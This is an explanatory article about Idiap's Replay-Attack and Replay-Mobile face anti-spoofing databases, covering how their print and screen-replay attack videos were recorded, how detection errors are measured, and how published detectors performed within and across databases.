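# Idiap's Replay-Attack and Replay-Mobile databases for detecting fake faces

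## What the databases contain and how they were made

Replay-Attack and Replay-Mobile are two collections of short face videos from the Idiap Research Institute in Martigny, Switzerland. In some videos, a person looks into the camera as if unlocking a device with their face. In others, the camera films a colour print of the person, or a photo or video of them on a screen. Researchers use the collections to build software that distinguishes real faces from these copies and to measure how often it makes mistakes. Idiap released Replay-Attack in 2012 and Replay-Mobile, made jointly with Gradiant, a telecommunications research centre in Vigo, Spain, in 2016.

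A presentation attack is an attempt to pass for someone by showing a camera a copy of their face. Older papers call this "spoofing". Software that guards against it is called presentation attack detection (PAD), attack detection or anti-spoofing. A video of the live person using the system honestly is called a real access, or "bona fide" in the standards.

### Why recognition alone lets a photograph through

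A face recognition system stores a description of each enrolled user and lets someone in if a new image matches it closely enough. The comparison doesn't test whether the face is live, so a sharp photograph of the right person is a good match. A system that works well with bad light and cheap cameras will probably also accept a slightly faded print.

Chingovska, Anjos and Marcel introduced Replay-Attack in *On the Effectiveness of Local Binary Patterns in Face Anti-spoofing* (2012). They attribute the weakness to engineers usually designing biometric systems to recognise identities without considering whether the person is live. An attacker needs only a picture, with no knowledge of the algorithm, and most people have pictures of themselves on the internet. They cite a 2009 demonstration at the Black Hat security conference, where two researchers got past a laptop's face login with a printed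 photo.

Other defences use extra sensors or tell the user to make a particular gesture. Chingovska and colleagues preferred fully automatic software that works with the existing camera, which they considered cheaper and less of a nuisance. The database therefore contains plain colour video of people who are not performing any particular action.

### How to count the errors

A detector gives each face a score, accepting the face as live if the score is above a threshold and rejecting it as an attack if the score is below. The false acceptance rate (FAR) is the share of attacks that the detector accepts as live. The false rejection rate (FRR) is the share of real accesses that it rejects as attacks. Raising the threshold lowers the FAR and raises the FRR, so neither rate means much alone. The equal error rate (EER) is the error rate at the threshold where the two are equal.

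The usual single figure is the half total error rate (HTER), which Anjos, Chakka and Marcel (2013), in *Motion-Based Counter-Measures to Photo Attacks in Face Recognition*, define for a threshold τ and a set of videos D:

HTER(τ, D) = (FAR(τ, D) + FRR(τ, D)) / 2

A hypothetical detector is tested on Replay-Attack's test set, which has 400 attacks and 80 real accesses. It accepts 20 of the attacks, a FAR of 5%, and rejects 8 of the real accesses, an FRR of 10%. Its HTER, the average of the two, is 7.5%. Its overall error rate is 28 out of 480, or just under 6%, which is lower only because attacks outnumber real accesses five to one. A program that labelled every face an attack would be right five times in six, but its HTER would be 50%, which is chance level.

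Idiap's databases are each split into three sets with no person in common, so that the threshold can be chosen without using the test scores. The training set is for fitting the detector. The development set is for choosing the threshold, and the recommended threshold is the point where FAR and FRR are equal. The test set is only for reporting errors at that threshold. Choosing the threshold after seeing the test scores can make the HTER misleadingly low, because a working login system has to fix its threshold before any attack.

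Even a properly measured HTER can hide a weakness to one type of attack. If all 20 of the attacks our invented detector accepted were prints, of which the test set has 80, it accepted 25% of the prints, although its overall FAR is only 5%. The international standard ISO/IEC 30107-3 therefore uses the attack presentation classification error rate (APCER), which is a FAR calculated separately for each attack type. Its bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) corresponds to the FRR. Papers often also report the ACER, the mean of the BPCER and the APCER for the worst attack type. For the invented detector, the ACER would be the mean of 25% and 10%, or 17.5%, while the HTER from the same decisions is 7.5%. The first edition of the standard is ISO (2017), and the current one is ISO (2023).

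### What was missing before 2012

Many early groups tested their detectors on private recordings, so nobody could compare the results fairly. The first public database for the purpose was the NUAA Photograph Imposter Database. According to the download page at NUAA, the Nanjing university that hosts the database, Tan and colleagues released it with a 2010 conference paper. *FaceSpoof Buster* (2019) lists 5,105 real images and 7,509 attack images of 15 people, all taken with a generic webcam. Because the database contains only still images, it cannot be used to test methods that look for blinking or head movement, and its only attacks are printed photographs.

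NUAA also had no development set, so Chingovska and colleagues made one from its training images. One of their detectors had an error rate of about 0.1% on that set and 19% on the test images. A separate development set is useful because a threshold that looks perfect on faces from the training images can be badly wrong on other faces.

CASIA-FASD, from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, came out in 2012 and was much richer than NUAA. *CASIA Anti-Spoofing Database*, an entry in a catalogue from the US standards institute NIST, lists 50 people with 12 videos each, three real and nine fake, at three image qualities. The attackers bent printed photos to give them some depth, cut out the eyes so that a person behind the paper could blink through the holes, or played back a video. Like NUAA, CASIA-FASD had no development set. Neither database included enrolment videos, which a face recognition system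 uses to learn what its users look like, so nobody could check whether the attacks would have fooled such a system.

Idiap's first such database, Print-Attack, had the three-way split but little variety. Anjos and Marcel (2011) presented it in *Counter-Measures to Photo Attacks in Face Recognition*. It has 200 real accesses and 200 attacks for 50 people, and every attack uses a printed photo. It was used in a competition that year, after which Idiap found three files with the wrong person's identity and replaced them. Idiap's *Print-Attack* page now sends visitors to Replay-Attack, which contains all of Print-Attack.

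### Replay-Attack

Replay-Attack keeps the 50 people and the recording set-up of Print-Attack and adds attacks with screens. Each person sat in front of a 13-inch Apple MacBook, whose built-in camera recorded colour video at 320 by 240 pixels and 25 frames a second. In the "controlled" condition, the office light was on, the blinds were down and the background was plain. In the "adverse" condition, daylight came in and the background was busier. Each person recorded two 15-second videos in each condition, for a total of 200 real accesses.

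Under the same lighting, the operator then photographed everyone with a 12.1-megapixel Canon camera and with an iPhone 3GS, and also took video. From this material came attacks in three forms:

- colour laser prints on plain A4 paper;
- photos and videos on the iPhone's screen, of 480 by 320 pixels;
- photos and videos on the screen of a first-generation iPad, of 1,024 by 768 pixels.

The operator presented each of these to the MacBook twice, once by hand and once on a fixed stand, for about ten seconds each time. Shaking hands can trick a detector that looks for blinks, while a stand keeps the picture still, which should make the attack easier to catch. There are two prints, four phone attacks and four tablet attacks, each recorded both ways, which makes 20 attack videos per person and 1,000 in the whole database.

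Anjos and colleagues describe the procedure in more detail for Photo-Attack, a sister database with the same set-up but only photographs. The laptop stood on a support about 15 centimetres high, and its screen showed people the output of a face detector so that they could adjust their distance. For the attack photos, the operator asked them to look straight ahead and cooperate, to give the attacks the best chance of success. The operator also kept the edges of the paper or screen out of the picture, because a detector could otherwise score well just by finding a rectangle.

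These attacks used better images than a thief would usually have, because the victim posed for them under the right lamp. But they were weak in another way, by the standards of the time, since even the iPhone's screen had only twice as many pixels as the camera filming it.

The 50 people are split at random into a training set of 15, a development set of 15 and a test set of 20. These sets hold 360, 360 and 480 videos of real accesses and attacks, or 1,200 in all. Many descriptions, including Idiap's *Replay-Attack* page, give the total as 1,300 because they also count 100 enrolment videos, two per person. Researchers can use these to train a face recognition system and see how many of the attacks get past it. The enrolment videos are not used to train or test attack detectors. Of the 1,300 clips, 300 show the live person, although Idiap's page describes them all as "attack attempts".

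Idiap defines "protocols", sets of attacks that researchers can test on, selected by type: print, mobile (the iPhone), highdef (the iPad), photo, video, and "grandtest", which includes everything. Each comes in three versions, for hand-held attacks, fixed ones or both, so the page counts 18 protocols, though its table has a seventh row, for photos on screens only, which would make 21. A paper can accurately describe a result on either print or grandtest as an error rate on Replay-Attack, but the print result covers only one type of attack.

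Two features of this design limit how any such figure can be interpreted. The first is that the test set has only 20 people, with four real accesses each, so a detector that always rejects one of them has an FRR of at least 5%, and that person adds 2.5 points to its HTER. Chingovska and colleagues scored every frame as an independent sample, which can hide how small the test set is because it turns a few hundred videos into many thousands of data points without adding any people. The second is that all three sets were made with the same MacBook, laser printer, iPhone and iPad, although the people in them differ, so a detector can learn the traces of that printer in training and use them again in the test.

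### Replay-Mobile

By 2016 people were logging in with phones. In *The REPLAY-MOBILE Face Presentation-Attack Database* (2016), Costa-Pazo, Bhattacharjee and colleagues argued that Replay-Attack's main problem for judging security on phones was its dated technology, with a very low-resolution laptop camera and attack screens and prints from the same period. CASIA-FASD had some sharp video, but from a dedicated camera. MSU-MFSD, a database of 35 people, included recordings from an Android phone, but at 720 by 480 pixels. Costa-Pazo and colleagues thought none of the three represented how people actually use a phone, holding it in the hand while the light and background change.

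The new database covers 40 people in two sessions, two weeks apart. In the first, the operator collected enrolment videos and the photos and videos for the attacks, with the room lights on and then off. In the second, each person stood, held an iPad Mini 2 tablet and then an LG G4 smartphone at eye level, and recorded about ten seconds with the front camera at 720 by 1,280 pixels. They did this in five scenes:

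- controlled, with the lights on, the blinds down and a plain background;
- adverse, with the lights off and the blinds half up;
- direct, facing a window in sunlight;
- lateral, with the sun from the side;
- diffuse, in an open hall.

For the attacks, the operator took 18-megapixel stills with a Nikon camera and full-HD video with the back camera of the LG G4. The team then displayed the photos and videos on a matte Philips monitor and laser-printed the photos on matte A4 paper. They chose matte surfaces because glossy paper and glass produce bright reflections that help reveal an attack. Each person has 16 attack videos, eight for each recording device.

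"Hand" and "fixed" mean different things in the two databases, which is easy to miss when comparing results. In Replay-Attack, "hand" means that the attacker holds the photo or screen. In Replay-Mobile, it means that the print stays still and someone holds the phone or tablet that records it.

For Replay-Mobile, the team chose the people for each set so that gender, age and glasses were evenly spread, whereas people in Replay-Attack were assigned at random. However, Replay-Mobile's test set is smaller than Replay-Attack's.

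| | Training | Development | Test | Enrolment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Replay-Attack** | | | | |
| People | 15 | 15 | 20 | 50 |
| Real accesses | 60 | 60 | 80 | 100 |
| Attacks | 300 | 300 | 400 | none |
| **Replay-Mobile** | | | | |
| People | 12 | 16 | 12 | 40 |
| Real accesses | 120 | 160 | 120 or 110 | 160 |
| Attacks | 192 | 256 | 192 | none |

Sources disagree about the total number of videos because they differ on the uncertain cell in the table, the number of real accesses in the test set. Costa-Pazo and colleagues count 1,200 videos, including 120 real accesses in the test set. Idiap's *Replay-Mobile* (2016) record on Zenodo, an online archive for research data, lists 1,190, including 110. Each participant recorded ten real accesses, so perhaps one participant's videos were dropped before release, but that is a guess. Some papers, including *A Dataset and Benchmark for Large Scale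 Multi Modal Face Anti Spoofing* (2019), give a third figure of 1,030, which is 1,190 without the enrolment videos.

Replay-Mobile fixed the faults it was meant to fix. The video is far sharper, the users hold real mobile devices, and the reflections are mostly gone. Its attacks are less varied, though, because they use one monitor and one printer, while Replay-Attack used a printer, a phone and a tablet.

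The recording plan also introduced differences between real accesses and attacks that have nothing to do with the face. Real accesses come from five scenes, but the attack material comes from only two, both with a plain background, so a sunlit window or an open hall behind the face indicates a real access. Users also held the device for every real access, while it sat on a stand for every attack with the monitor. A detector could exploit either difference without learning anything about faces, and the videos alone cannot rule this out for any particular detector.

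### Money, code and access

Replay-Attack came out of TABULA RASA, a European Union project on attacks against biometric systems, from fingerprint to gait recognition. Hadid (2014), a participant, dates the project to 2010–2014. Idiap led its 12 organisations, and Sébastien Marcel, an author of both databases' papers, was the coordinator. SecureIDNews' *EU funds biometrics research project, shifts focus to spoofing* reported that the EU contributed about €4.4 million and the partners €1.6 million. The project also invited outsiders to try to deceive various biometric systems. According to Startupticker's *Successful EU-funded project led by Idiap*, the most innovative entry used make-up to impersonate the victim, an attack that neither database contains. Replay-Mobile received funding from the Galician innovation agency, the Swiss Center for Biometrics Recognition and Test, and TeSLA, an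 EU project on trust in online assessment.

Idiap released the code for its first experiments on both databases through Bob, its free toolbox for signal processing and machine learning. Other groups can therefore rerun the original detectors as well as compare their results with the published ones.

The 2012 paper described Replay-Attack as freely available for public use, but both databases are now restricted files on Zenodo. Idiap's *Replay-Attack* (2012) record there has the same terms as the Replay-Mobile record. Access requires a signed licence agreement and is limited to non-commercial research, so a company may not use the videos to develop a product. The signatory must hold a permanent position and write from an academic or professional address. A doctoral student therefore needs a permanent colleague to sign.

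## Tests inside a single database

In a same-database test, the training, development and test videos all come from one collection, so the recording equipment is the same throughout. This makes it the easiest kind of test. On Replay-Attack, the error fell from about 15% in 2012 to zero, with the first zero results coming only a year after the database's release.

### The 2012 baseline

Chingovska and colleagues published Replay-Attack together with a simple texture-based detector for other groups to beat. Skin absorbs, reflects and scatters light differently from paper or a display, so a copy of a face should have a slightly different fine texture from a live one, even if a person can't see the difference.

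In each frame, the detector finds the face, crops it and resizes the crop to 64 by 64 pixels. It then computes a local binary pattern (LBP) for each pixel by comparing the pixel with its eight neighbours and writing 1 for each neighbour that is at least as bright and 0 for each darker one.

Suppose a pixel has a grey level of 90, and its neighbours, clockwise from the top left, have levels of 120, 115, 95, 70, 60, 65, 80 and 100. Comparing each neighbour with the pixel gives 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1. The pixel's code is therefore 11100001 in binary, or 225. It describes an edge, with a bright side at the top left and a dark side at the bottom right.

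Eight digits allow 256 codes. The detector gives a separate bin to each of the 58 "uniform" codes, whose digits change at most twice around the circle, as in the example. These codes describe simple features such as edges, corners and flat patches. All the other codes share one bin. If the neighbour at 115 had been at 85 instead, the code would have been 10100001, which has four changes, and would have gone into the shared bin.

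The detector counts how many pixels fall into each of the 59 bins and divides by the total. This reduces a face to 59 numbers, with no record of where on the face each pattern was. Chingovska and colleagues also tried to keep some of this information with a separate histogram for each of nine blocks of the face, but the error stayed at about 34% with their simplest classifier.

The classifier made much more difference:

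| Features and classifier | Development HTER | Test HTER |
|---|---|---|
| 59 numbers, chi-squared | 31.24% | 34.01% |
| 59 numbers, LDA | 19.60% | 17.17% |
| 59 numbers, SVM | 14.84% | 15.16% |
| 833 numbers, SVM | 13.90% | 13.87% |

The chi-squared method averages the histograms of the real accesses in the training set and measures how far a new histogram is from that average. It does not use the attacks, which Chingovska and colleagues thought too varied to have a useful average. It had worked very well on printed photos alone, so the attacks shown on screens probably caused its errors here. Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) uses both real accesses and attacks to find the weighted sum of the 59 numbers that best separates them, which halved the error. A support vector machine (SVM), which can draw a curved boundary, reduced the error by only two more percentage points and was slow because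 it had to keep 25,717 training frames for comparison.

### How 2.5% became 13.17%

The last row of the table is for a rival method that Jukka Määttä, Abdenour Hadid and Matti Pietikäinen of the University of Oulu published in 2011. It combines LBP histograms at two scales. They reported an error of 2.5% on NUAA, the older database of printed photos, but Chingovska and colleagues got 13.17% with their own version.

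They asked the Oulu group for the original feature files and ran their own classifier on them, which gave 4.23%. Most of the gap therefore came from the features. The method gives each pixel a code by comparing it with points on a circle around it. Many of these points fall between pixels, so the program has to estimate their brightness. Oulu's Matlab program made small rounding errors in these estimates, which led to wrong codes for about 4% of the pixels in some test images.

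The wrong codes gave better results, and Chingovska and colleagues could not explain why. Rounding matters most in flat patches, where a pixel and its neighbours are equally bright and the smallest error turns a 1 into a 0. The fault could have helped to separate the live faces from the prints in NUAA if the two differ in how many flat patches they have, but this is a guess. Readers of the 2011 paper had no way to know that the 2.5% depended on a software fault.

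### The 2013 competition

Eight teams entered a competition on Replay-Attack in 2013. Chingovska, Yang and colleagues (2013), in *The 2nd Competition on Counter Measures to 2D Face Spoofing Attacks*, give the results as percentages, which correspond to these numbers of videos:

| Team | What the detector used | Attacks accepted, of 400 | Real accesses rejected, of 80 | Test HTER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
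| CASIA | motion and texture | 0 | 0 | 0.00% |
| LNMIIT | motion and texture | 0 | 0 | 0.00% |
| MUVIS | texture of the whole scene | 0 | 2 | 1.25% |
| PRA Lab | colour, edges and texture | 0 | 2 | 1.25% |
| MaskDown | motion and texture | 0 | 4 | 2.50% |
| IGD | signs of a pulse | 68 | 1 | 9.13% |
| ATVS | image quality | 11 | 17 | 12.00% |
| Unicamp | noise patterns over time | 50 | 15 | 15.62% |

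The CASIA team, from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, relied partly on the fact that a person in a live video moves against a still background, while in an attack the whole picture tends to move together or not at all. Its program measured motion in 11 regions of the head, torso and background, and combined this with the LBP texture of the head in one random frame. The LNMIIT team, from an institute in Jaipur, India, combined the texture of the face, a check on whether face and background move together, and an analysis of the background's texture.

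Chingovska and colleagues suggested that the combination won because detecting different attacks requires different clues. That is plausible, but the table is weak evidence for it. MUVIS and PRA Lab used no motion and were only two videos behind the winners, while MaskDown also used the combination and was four behind.

The ATVS result shows how much a detector's performance depends on who is in the test set. With the same camera and rooms, that detector rejected none of the 60 real accesses in the development set but 17 of the 80 in the test set. Each person has four real accesses, so the rejections must involve at least five of the 20 people in the test set.

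The competition was also flawed because the teams had all three sets, including the test videos, from the start. For the final round, the organisers sent them anonymous 100-frame (four-second) clips from those same test videos, with random starting points. A team could have tuned its detector to the test videos, perhaps without meaning to, by keeping whichever version did best on them. There is no sign that the winners did this, but the two error rates of zero are better evidence that real and fake faces can be told apart in these videos than that either detector would do as well on new ones.

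### What zero errors can prove

Making no mistakes on the test set would prove little, even if a detector's makers had never looked at that set. If the 80 real-access test videos were independent of one another, a detector that wrongly rejects 3.7% of all real accesses would still have about a 5% chance of accepting all 80 (0.963^80 ≈ 0.05).

The videos in Replay-Attack's test set are not independent, because they show only 20 people. Suppose a detector always fails for certain people, perhaps because of their skin or glasses. If those people made up 14% of the population, a random group of 20 would still include none of them about one time in 20. For Replay-Mobile, which has 12 people in its test set, the same would be true if they made up 22%.

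The 400 attacks look like stronger evidence, but they all come from the same printer, phone and tablet.

Small differences between detectors mean just as little. One wrongly rejected real access adds 1.25 points to the FRR and so 0.625 points to the HTER. Safaa El-Din, Moustafa and Mahdi (2020), in *Deep convolutional neural networks for face and iris presentation attack detection*, tested two neural networks on Replay-Attack. InceptionV3 had an HTER of 0% and MobileNetV2 had 0.63%, which is what a single rejected real video would produce. They also trained each network three times and reported the lowest error, which selects the result by its test score and can reduce one or two errors to zero.

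### Detectors that look beyond the face

The 2012 baseline uses only the face, but both winners in 2013 also used the background. This is less of a problem when the background clues come from the attack itself. In Replay-Attack, the print or screen fills the picture, so the background in an attack video is also a copy and may be blurred or show reflections. These clues would help less against someone holding up a small print with the actual room visible behind it. The open halls and sunlit windows in Replay-Mobile are worse clues because the attack does not cause them.

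In *Learn Convolutional Neural Network for Face Anti-Spoofing*, Yang, Lei and Li (2014) measured how much the background helps in detecting fake faces. They used a convolutional neural network, which learns its own image filters instead of using a fixed method like LBP, and trained it on five sizes of crop, from the face alone to a box 2.6 times as wide. On CASIA-FASD, where the borders of the photos are visible in the larger crops, the average HTER fell from 7.63% for the face alone to 5.08% for the middle size, then rose to 7.49% for the largest.

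On Replay-Attack, where the borders are out of view, the face alone had the lowest average HTER, at 2.30%, compared with 2.43% to 3.19% for the larger crops. So a detector can do well on this database without the background. On the development set, however, the face alone did worst, with an EER of 7.33%, while every larger crop was under 4%. Yang and colleagues attribute this to differences between the development and test sets. With 15 people in one and 20 in the other, it is hard to say which result is more reliable.

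Researchers have also tried to see what a trained network responds to. Safaa El-Din and colleagues, whose crops were twice as wide as the face, found a filter that reacted to noise on the plain background of photos displayed on a phone. They showed only a few hand-picked filters out of 1,280, so this example does not show how much the network relied on that noise. *Myope Models* (2021) used ROSE-Youtu, a newer database of 20 people with prints, replays and paper masks. In the replay attack it examined, models with access to the background used reflections in the image, while models without the background had no visible reason for their decision. For a paper mask, the models concentrated on the mask itself.

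*Myope Models* argues for keeping the background, partly because it makes decisions easier to explain. That seems right when the explanation points to reflections, but on Replay-Mobile, an explanation that pointed to the background would be a reason to distrust the result.

### Two baselines on Replay-Mobile

Costa-Pazo and colleagues tested two detectors on Replay-Mobile in 2016. One computes 18 measures of image quality over the entire frame to detect the damage that copying does to a picture. These measures are a subset of the 25 that the ATVS team had used in the competition. Because there is no perfect original to compare with, the ATVS program measured how each frame differed from a slightly blurred version of itself.

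The other detector uses Gabor filters, which respond to stripes of a particular width and direction. It applies 40 filters at each of 100 points on the face, giving 4,000 numbers, and ignores the background. Both detectors use an SVM to decide, and Costa-Pazo and colleagues counted errors by frame:

| | Image quality | Gabor |
|---|---|---|
| HTER, photo on a monitor | 7.70% | 8.64% |
| HTER, video on a monitor | 13.64% | 9.53% |
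| HTER, print, camera on a stand | 4.22% | 9.40% |
| HTER, print, camera in the hand | 5.43% | 8.99% |
| **HTER, all attacks** | **7.80%** | **9.13%** |
| APCER | 19.87% | 7.91% |
| BPCER | 7.40% | 11.15% |
| **ACER** | **13.64%** | **9.53%** |

The image-quality method has a better HTER over all attacks than the Gabor method, but a clearly worse ACER. The HTER combines all attacks, so the image-quality detector's very good results on prints offset its poor results on videos shown on a monitor. The ACER uses the APCER, which reflects only each detector's worst kind of attack. The image-quality detector accepts almost 20% of the frames from monitor videos, while Gabor accepts about 8% of the frames from its own worst kind of attack.

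An attacker can choose what to show the camera, and one who knew about this weakness would use a video. The ACER ranking is therefore more useful for security, and Costa-Pazo and colleagues also considered the Gabor method more robust. However, the Gabor method rejects about one in nine real frames. The image-quality detector uses the whole frame, so the halls and windows in the background may also have improved its results.

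The same quality measures and type of classifier had an HTER of 5.28% on Replay-Attack. Costa-Pazo and colleagues expected Replay-Mobile to be harder because its attacks use better equipment.

### From hard benchmark to solved one

*Face anti-spoofing based on color texture analysis* (2015) called Replay-Attack and CASIA-FASD the most challenging benchmarks in the field. Researchers had adopted the two databases quickly and widely, according to *A Survey on Anti-Spoofing Methods for Face Recognition with RGB Cameras* (Ming, Visani and colleagues, 2020). *FaceSpoof Buster* selected Replay-Attack and two other databases because so many earlier papers had used them, and a new method needs earlier results for comparison.

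The survey lists same-database results on Replay-Attack by year. The HTER falls from 13.87% in 2012 to 2.14% in 2014, with Yang and colleagues' network. It reaches 0.72% in 2017, with a network that combines small patches of the face with an estimate of its depth. A 2016 method reached 2.20% without a neural network by computing LBP codes on colour channels, so much of what the 2012 baseline missed was in the colour. The list leaves out the two 0% results from the 2013 competition, which makes the progress look steadier than it was.

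In February 2026, Khan reported an HTER of 0.0% on both Replay-Attack and Replay-Mobile, averaged over repeated training runs, in *Face Presentation Attack Detection via Content-Adaptive Spatial Operators*. The network is small enough to run on a phone and needs only one frame. Such results were common by then, and Khan lists seven other results of zero on Replay-Attack from 2024 and 2025 and four on Replay-Mobile from 2025. Safaa El-Din and colleagues had already reported zero on both databases in 2020.

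Some entries in Khan's list are even closer together than they look. If each video counts once, the smallest possible HTER above zero on Replay-Attack is 0.125%, for one accepted attack. Results such as 0.02% and 0.03% must therefore come from counting frames or other pieces of video. Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so counting them separately gives finer error rates but adds little evidence.

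Khan takes the zeros as a sign of strong generalisation under controlled conditions, which is a strong conclusion to draw from same-database tests. The network's input also includes more than the face, since it is the largest square that fits in the middle of the frame. Khan's heat maps show the network responding mostly to facial features and the edges of masks and prints, but they come from ROSE-Youtu, so they don't show whether the network used the scenery in Replay-Mobile.

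When many detectors get perfect scores on a test, it can no longer be used to rank them. Khan's network still had an HTER of 0.82% on ROSE-Youtu and 3.11% on SiW-Mv2, a database with 14 kinds of attack. Khan used ROSE-Youtu to compare versions of the design. For example, shrinking the input from 256 to 64 pixels a side raised the HTER there from 0.82% to 7.70%.

Replay-Attack and Replay-Mobile remain useful for catching mistakes. If a modern network trained on Replay-Attack in the normal way has an HTER of 10%, something is probably wrong with the code or the data. A group that re-creates a published detector can also check its version against the published figure. The videos can still be hard to classify if researchers leave some data out of training, such as all the attacks. Khan's list includes a 2021 anomaly detector with an HTER of 17.21% on Replay-Mobile, a year after Safaa El-Din and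 colleagues reported zero.

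## Tests across databases

A cross-database test uses one database to train a detector and set its threshold, and another to measure its errors. The people, rooms, cameras and attack equipment all change at once, as they would if a company installed the detector on its customers' phones. Errors are usually much higher than in same-database tests. Idiap researchers published evidence of this a year after releasing Replay-Attack.

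### Idiap tests its own benchmark

In 2013, de Freitas Pereira, Anjos and colleagues, in *Can face anti-spoofing countermeasures work in a real world scenario?*, tested three detectors that they or their Idiap colleagues had designed:

- a motion detector, which measures how much the face and the background change from frame to frame, reduces every 20 frames to five numbers and passes these to a very small neural network;
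- the LBP texture detector from 2012, with an SVM;
- LBP-TOP, which computes LBP codes on ordinary frames and also on slices through the stack of frames, so that it captures how texture changes over time.

Researchers trained each detector on Replay-Attack and tested it on CASIA-FASD, then did the reverse. CASIA-FASD has no development set, so they divided its training videos into five parts, trained on four, set the threshold on the fifth, and averaged the results of five runs. They used the same face-detection program on both databases so that it could not cause a difference in the results.

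| HTER | Trained on Replay-Attack, tested on Replay-Attack | Trained on Replay-Attack, tested on CASIA-FASD | Trained on CASIA-FASD, tested on CASIA-FASD | Trained on CASIA-FASD, tested on Replay-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motion | 11.79% | 48.28% | 30.33% | 50.25% |
| LBP-TOP | 8.51% | 61.33% | 23.75% | 50.64% |
| LBP | 15.45% | 57.90% | 23.19% | 47.05% |

The six cross-database errors average 52.6%, slightly worse than chance. An HTER above 50% means that the detector accepts a larger share of the attacks than of the real accesses. When LBP-TOP was trained on Replay-Attack and tested on CASIA-FASD, the difference between those shares was almost 23 percentage points. The features it had learned to associate with live faces were more common in CASIA-FASD's attacks than in its real accesses.

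De Freitas Pereira and colleagues also plotted the errors at every possible threshold. The curves for the two databases were far apart, so a better threshold would not have restored the original accuracy. The main problem was therefore not the threshold, which can be wrong for a new database even if the detector still gives live faces higher scores than fakes.

The reported "degradation", which is the rise in error divided by the starting error, averages about 247%. For LBP-TOP trained on Replay-Attack, it is (61.33 − 8.51) / 8.51, or 621%. For LBP trained on CASIA-FASD, it is only 103% because the error started at 23.19%, although that detector also ended up near chance. A low starting error inflates the percentage. A detector with an error of 0.1% on its own database and 5% on another would have a degradation of 4,900% and still be far better than any of these three. The plain rise in HTER,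 which averages 34 percentage points, is easier to interpret.

### Training on both databases

De Freitas Pereira and colleagues then tried two remedies. In joint training, they pooled the training videos of both databases and set one threshold on the pooled development videos. In score fusion, they trained one copy of the detector on each database, put the two scores on a common scale and added them.

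| HTER | Trained on the test database only | Joint training | Score fusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motion, Replay-Attack | 11.79% | 24.14% | 12.39% |
| Motion, CASIA-FASD | 30.33% | 43.30% | 32.08% |
| LBP-TOP, Replay-Attack | 8.51% | 10.67% | 26.04% |
| LBP-TOP, CASIA-FASD | 23.75% | 42.04% | 38.18% |
| LBP, Replay-Attack | 15.45% | 19.07% | 21.66% |
| LBP, CASIA-FASD | 23.19% | 45.92% | 47.16% |

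Joint training worked fairly well for the two texture detectors on Replay-Attack but left all three detectors with error rates above 42% on CASIA-FASD, much worse than training on CASIA-FASD alone. De Freitas Pereira and colleagues attributed this to Replay-Attack having twice as many videos. The data used to set the threshold may have been even more imbalanced. If they held out the same fifth of CASIA-FASD's training videos as before, the pooled development set had 360 videos from Replay-Attack and only 48 from CASIA-FASD.

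Fusion almost restored the motion detector's original results, but LBP stayed near chance on CASIA-FASD. To explain the difference, they measured how far the two copies of each detector were right about the same samples:

Q = (N₁₁N₀₀ − N₀₁N₁₀) / (N₁₁N₀₀ + N₀₁N₁₀)

N₁₁ is the number of samples that both copies classify correctly, N₀₀ is the number that both get wrong, and the other two are the numbers that only one gets right. Q is near 0 if the copies' mistakes are unrelated, and negative if one tends to be right where the other is wrong. For the motion detector, Q was 0.11 and −0.14 on the two databases. For both texture detectors it was −0.41 on CASIA-FASD, so adding the scores there mixed correct answers with wrong ones.

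Both remedies used training videos from the two databases, so neither experiment measured performance on a database left out of training. De Freitas Pereira and colleagues knew of no third public video database to test, and they called any benefit on new databases speculative.

### Why the detectors failed to transfer

They suggested that the features suited one database better than the other, that the types and styles of attack were hard to generalise from, and that the classifiers had overfitted. They did not isolate any of these causes. Their evidence for overfitting is that the SVMs in the texture detectors kept about 35% of the training data for comparison, a sign that they had partly memorised it. But overfitting in the classifier cannot be the whole explanation, because the motion detector's tiny network, which had much less room to memorise, also fell to chance level on the other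 database.

The way the attackers held the photos plausibly explains the motion detector's results across databases. In Replay-Attack, a fake face and its background move together, but in CASIA-FASD the real room can be visible around the photo and stay still, much as it does behind a live person.

The camera is another possible cause, since Replay-Attack has only one and CASIA-FASD has three image qualities. In *Rethinking Domain Generalization for Face Anti-spoofing*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023) mapped the features that a modern network computes for faces from several databases. The features of some CASIA-FASD faces were similar to those from a high-resolution database, while others were similar to those from Replay-Attack. The features therefore still reflected image quality, which a detector could wrongly rely on if, for example, most of the sharp faces in its training data were fakes.

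Testing these causes separately requires a database designed for it. Boulkenafet, Komulainen and colleagues released one, OULU-NPU, in 2017, with videos of 55 people from the front cameras of six phones. They wrote that existing databases had begun to cover varied attacks and conditions, but that the standard protocols did not encourage researchers to check whether a detector generalised across them. OULU-NPU has four protocols. The first holds back certain recording conditions from training, the second certain printers and screens, the third one camera, and the fourth all three.

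Ibrahim, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) ran all four tests in *DINOFAS*. Their detector adapts DINOv3, a large image model trained without labels, and scores each face by its distance from a learned "typical" live face. Its ACER was 1.67% in new conditions, 1.87% with new printers and screens, 0.17% with a new camera, and 2.92% with everything new. When they instead trained it on three other databases and tested it on OULU-NPU, the HTER was 7.77%, although HTER is usually the more lenient measure. A new camera alone seems to matter little, at least when all the cameras belong to phones of about the same age, but this is weak evidence about moving from a 2012 laptop to a phone.

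### The four-database benchmark

Most recent papers use a benchmark with four databases: OULU-NPU (O), CASIA-FASD (C), Idiap Replay-Attack (I) and Michigan State University's MSU-MFSD (M). Researchers train on three and test on the fourth, then repeat this until each has been the test database. They call the benchmark OCIM or MICO and write the test on Replay-Attack as "OCM→I".

Reported error rates on Replay-Attack have fallen substantially for methods trained only on other databases. SSDG (2020) groups the live faces from all the training databases into one cluster and keeps each database's attacks in a separate cluster. Its half total error rate (HTER) was 11.71%. FLIP (2023) reached 4.25% by starting from CLIP, a model trained on captioned images, and matching faces to written descriptions of real and fake ones. I-FAS, which uses a language model that can process images and gives a one-sentence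 reason for each verdict, reached 3.22%.

More training data probably explains some of the improvement. *DIME* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists an HTER of 29.14% on Replay-Attack for an LBP-TOP method that was not trained on that database. This is still high, but well below the 50.64% of 2013, when LBP-TOP was trained only on CASIA-FASD.

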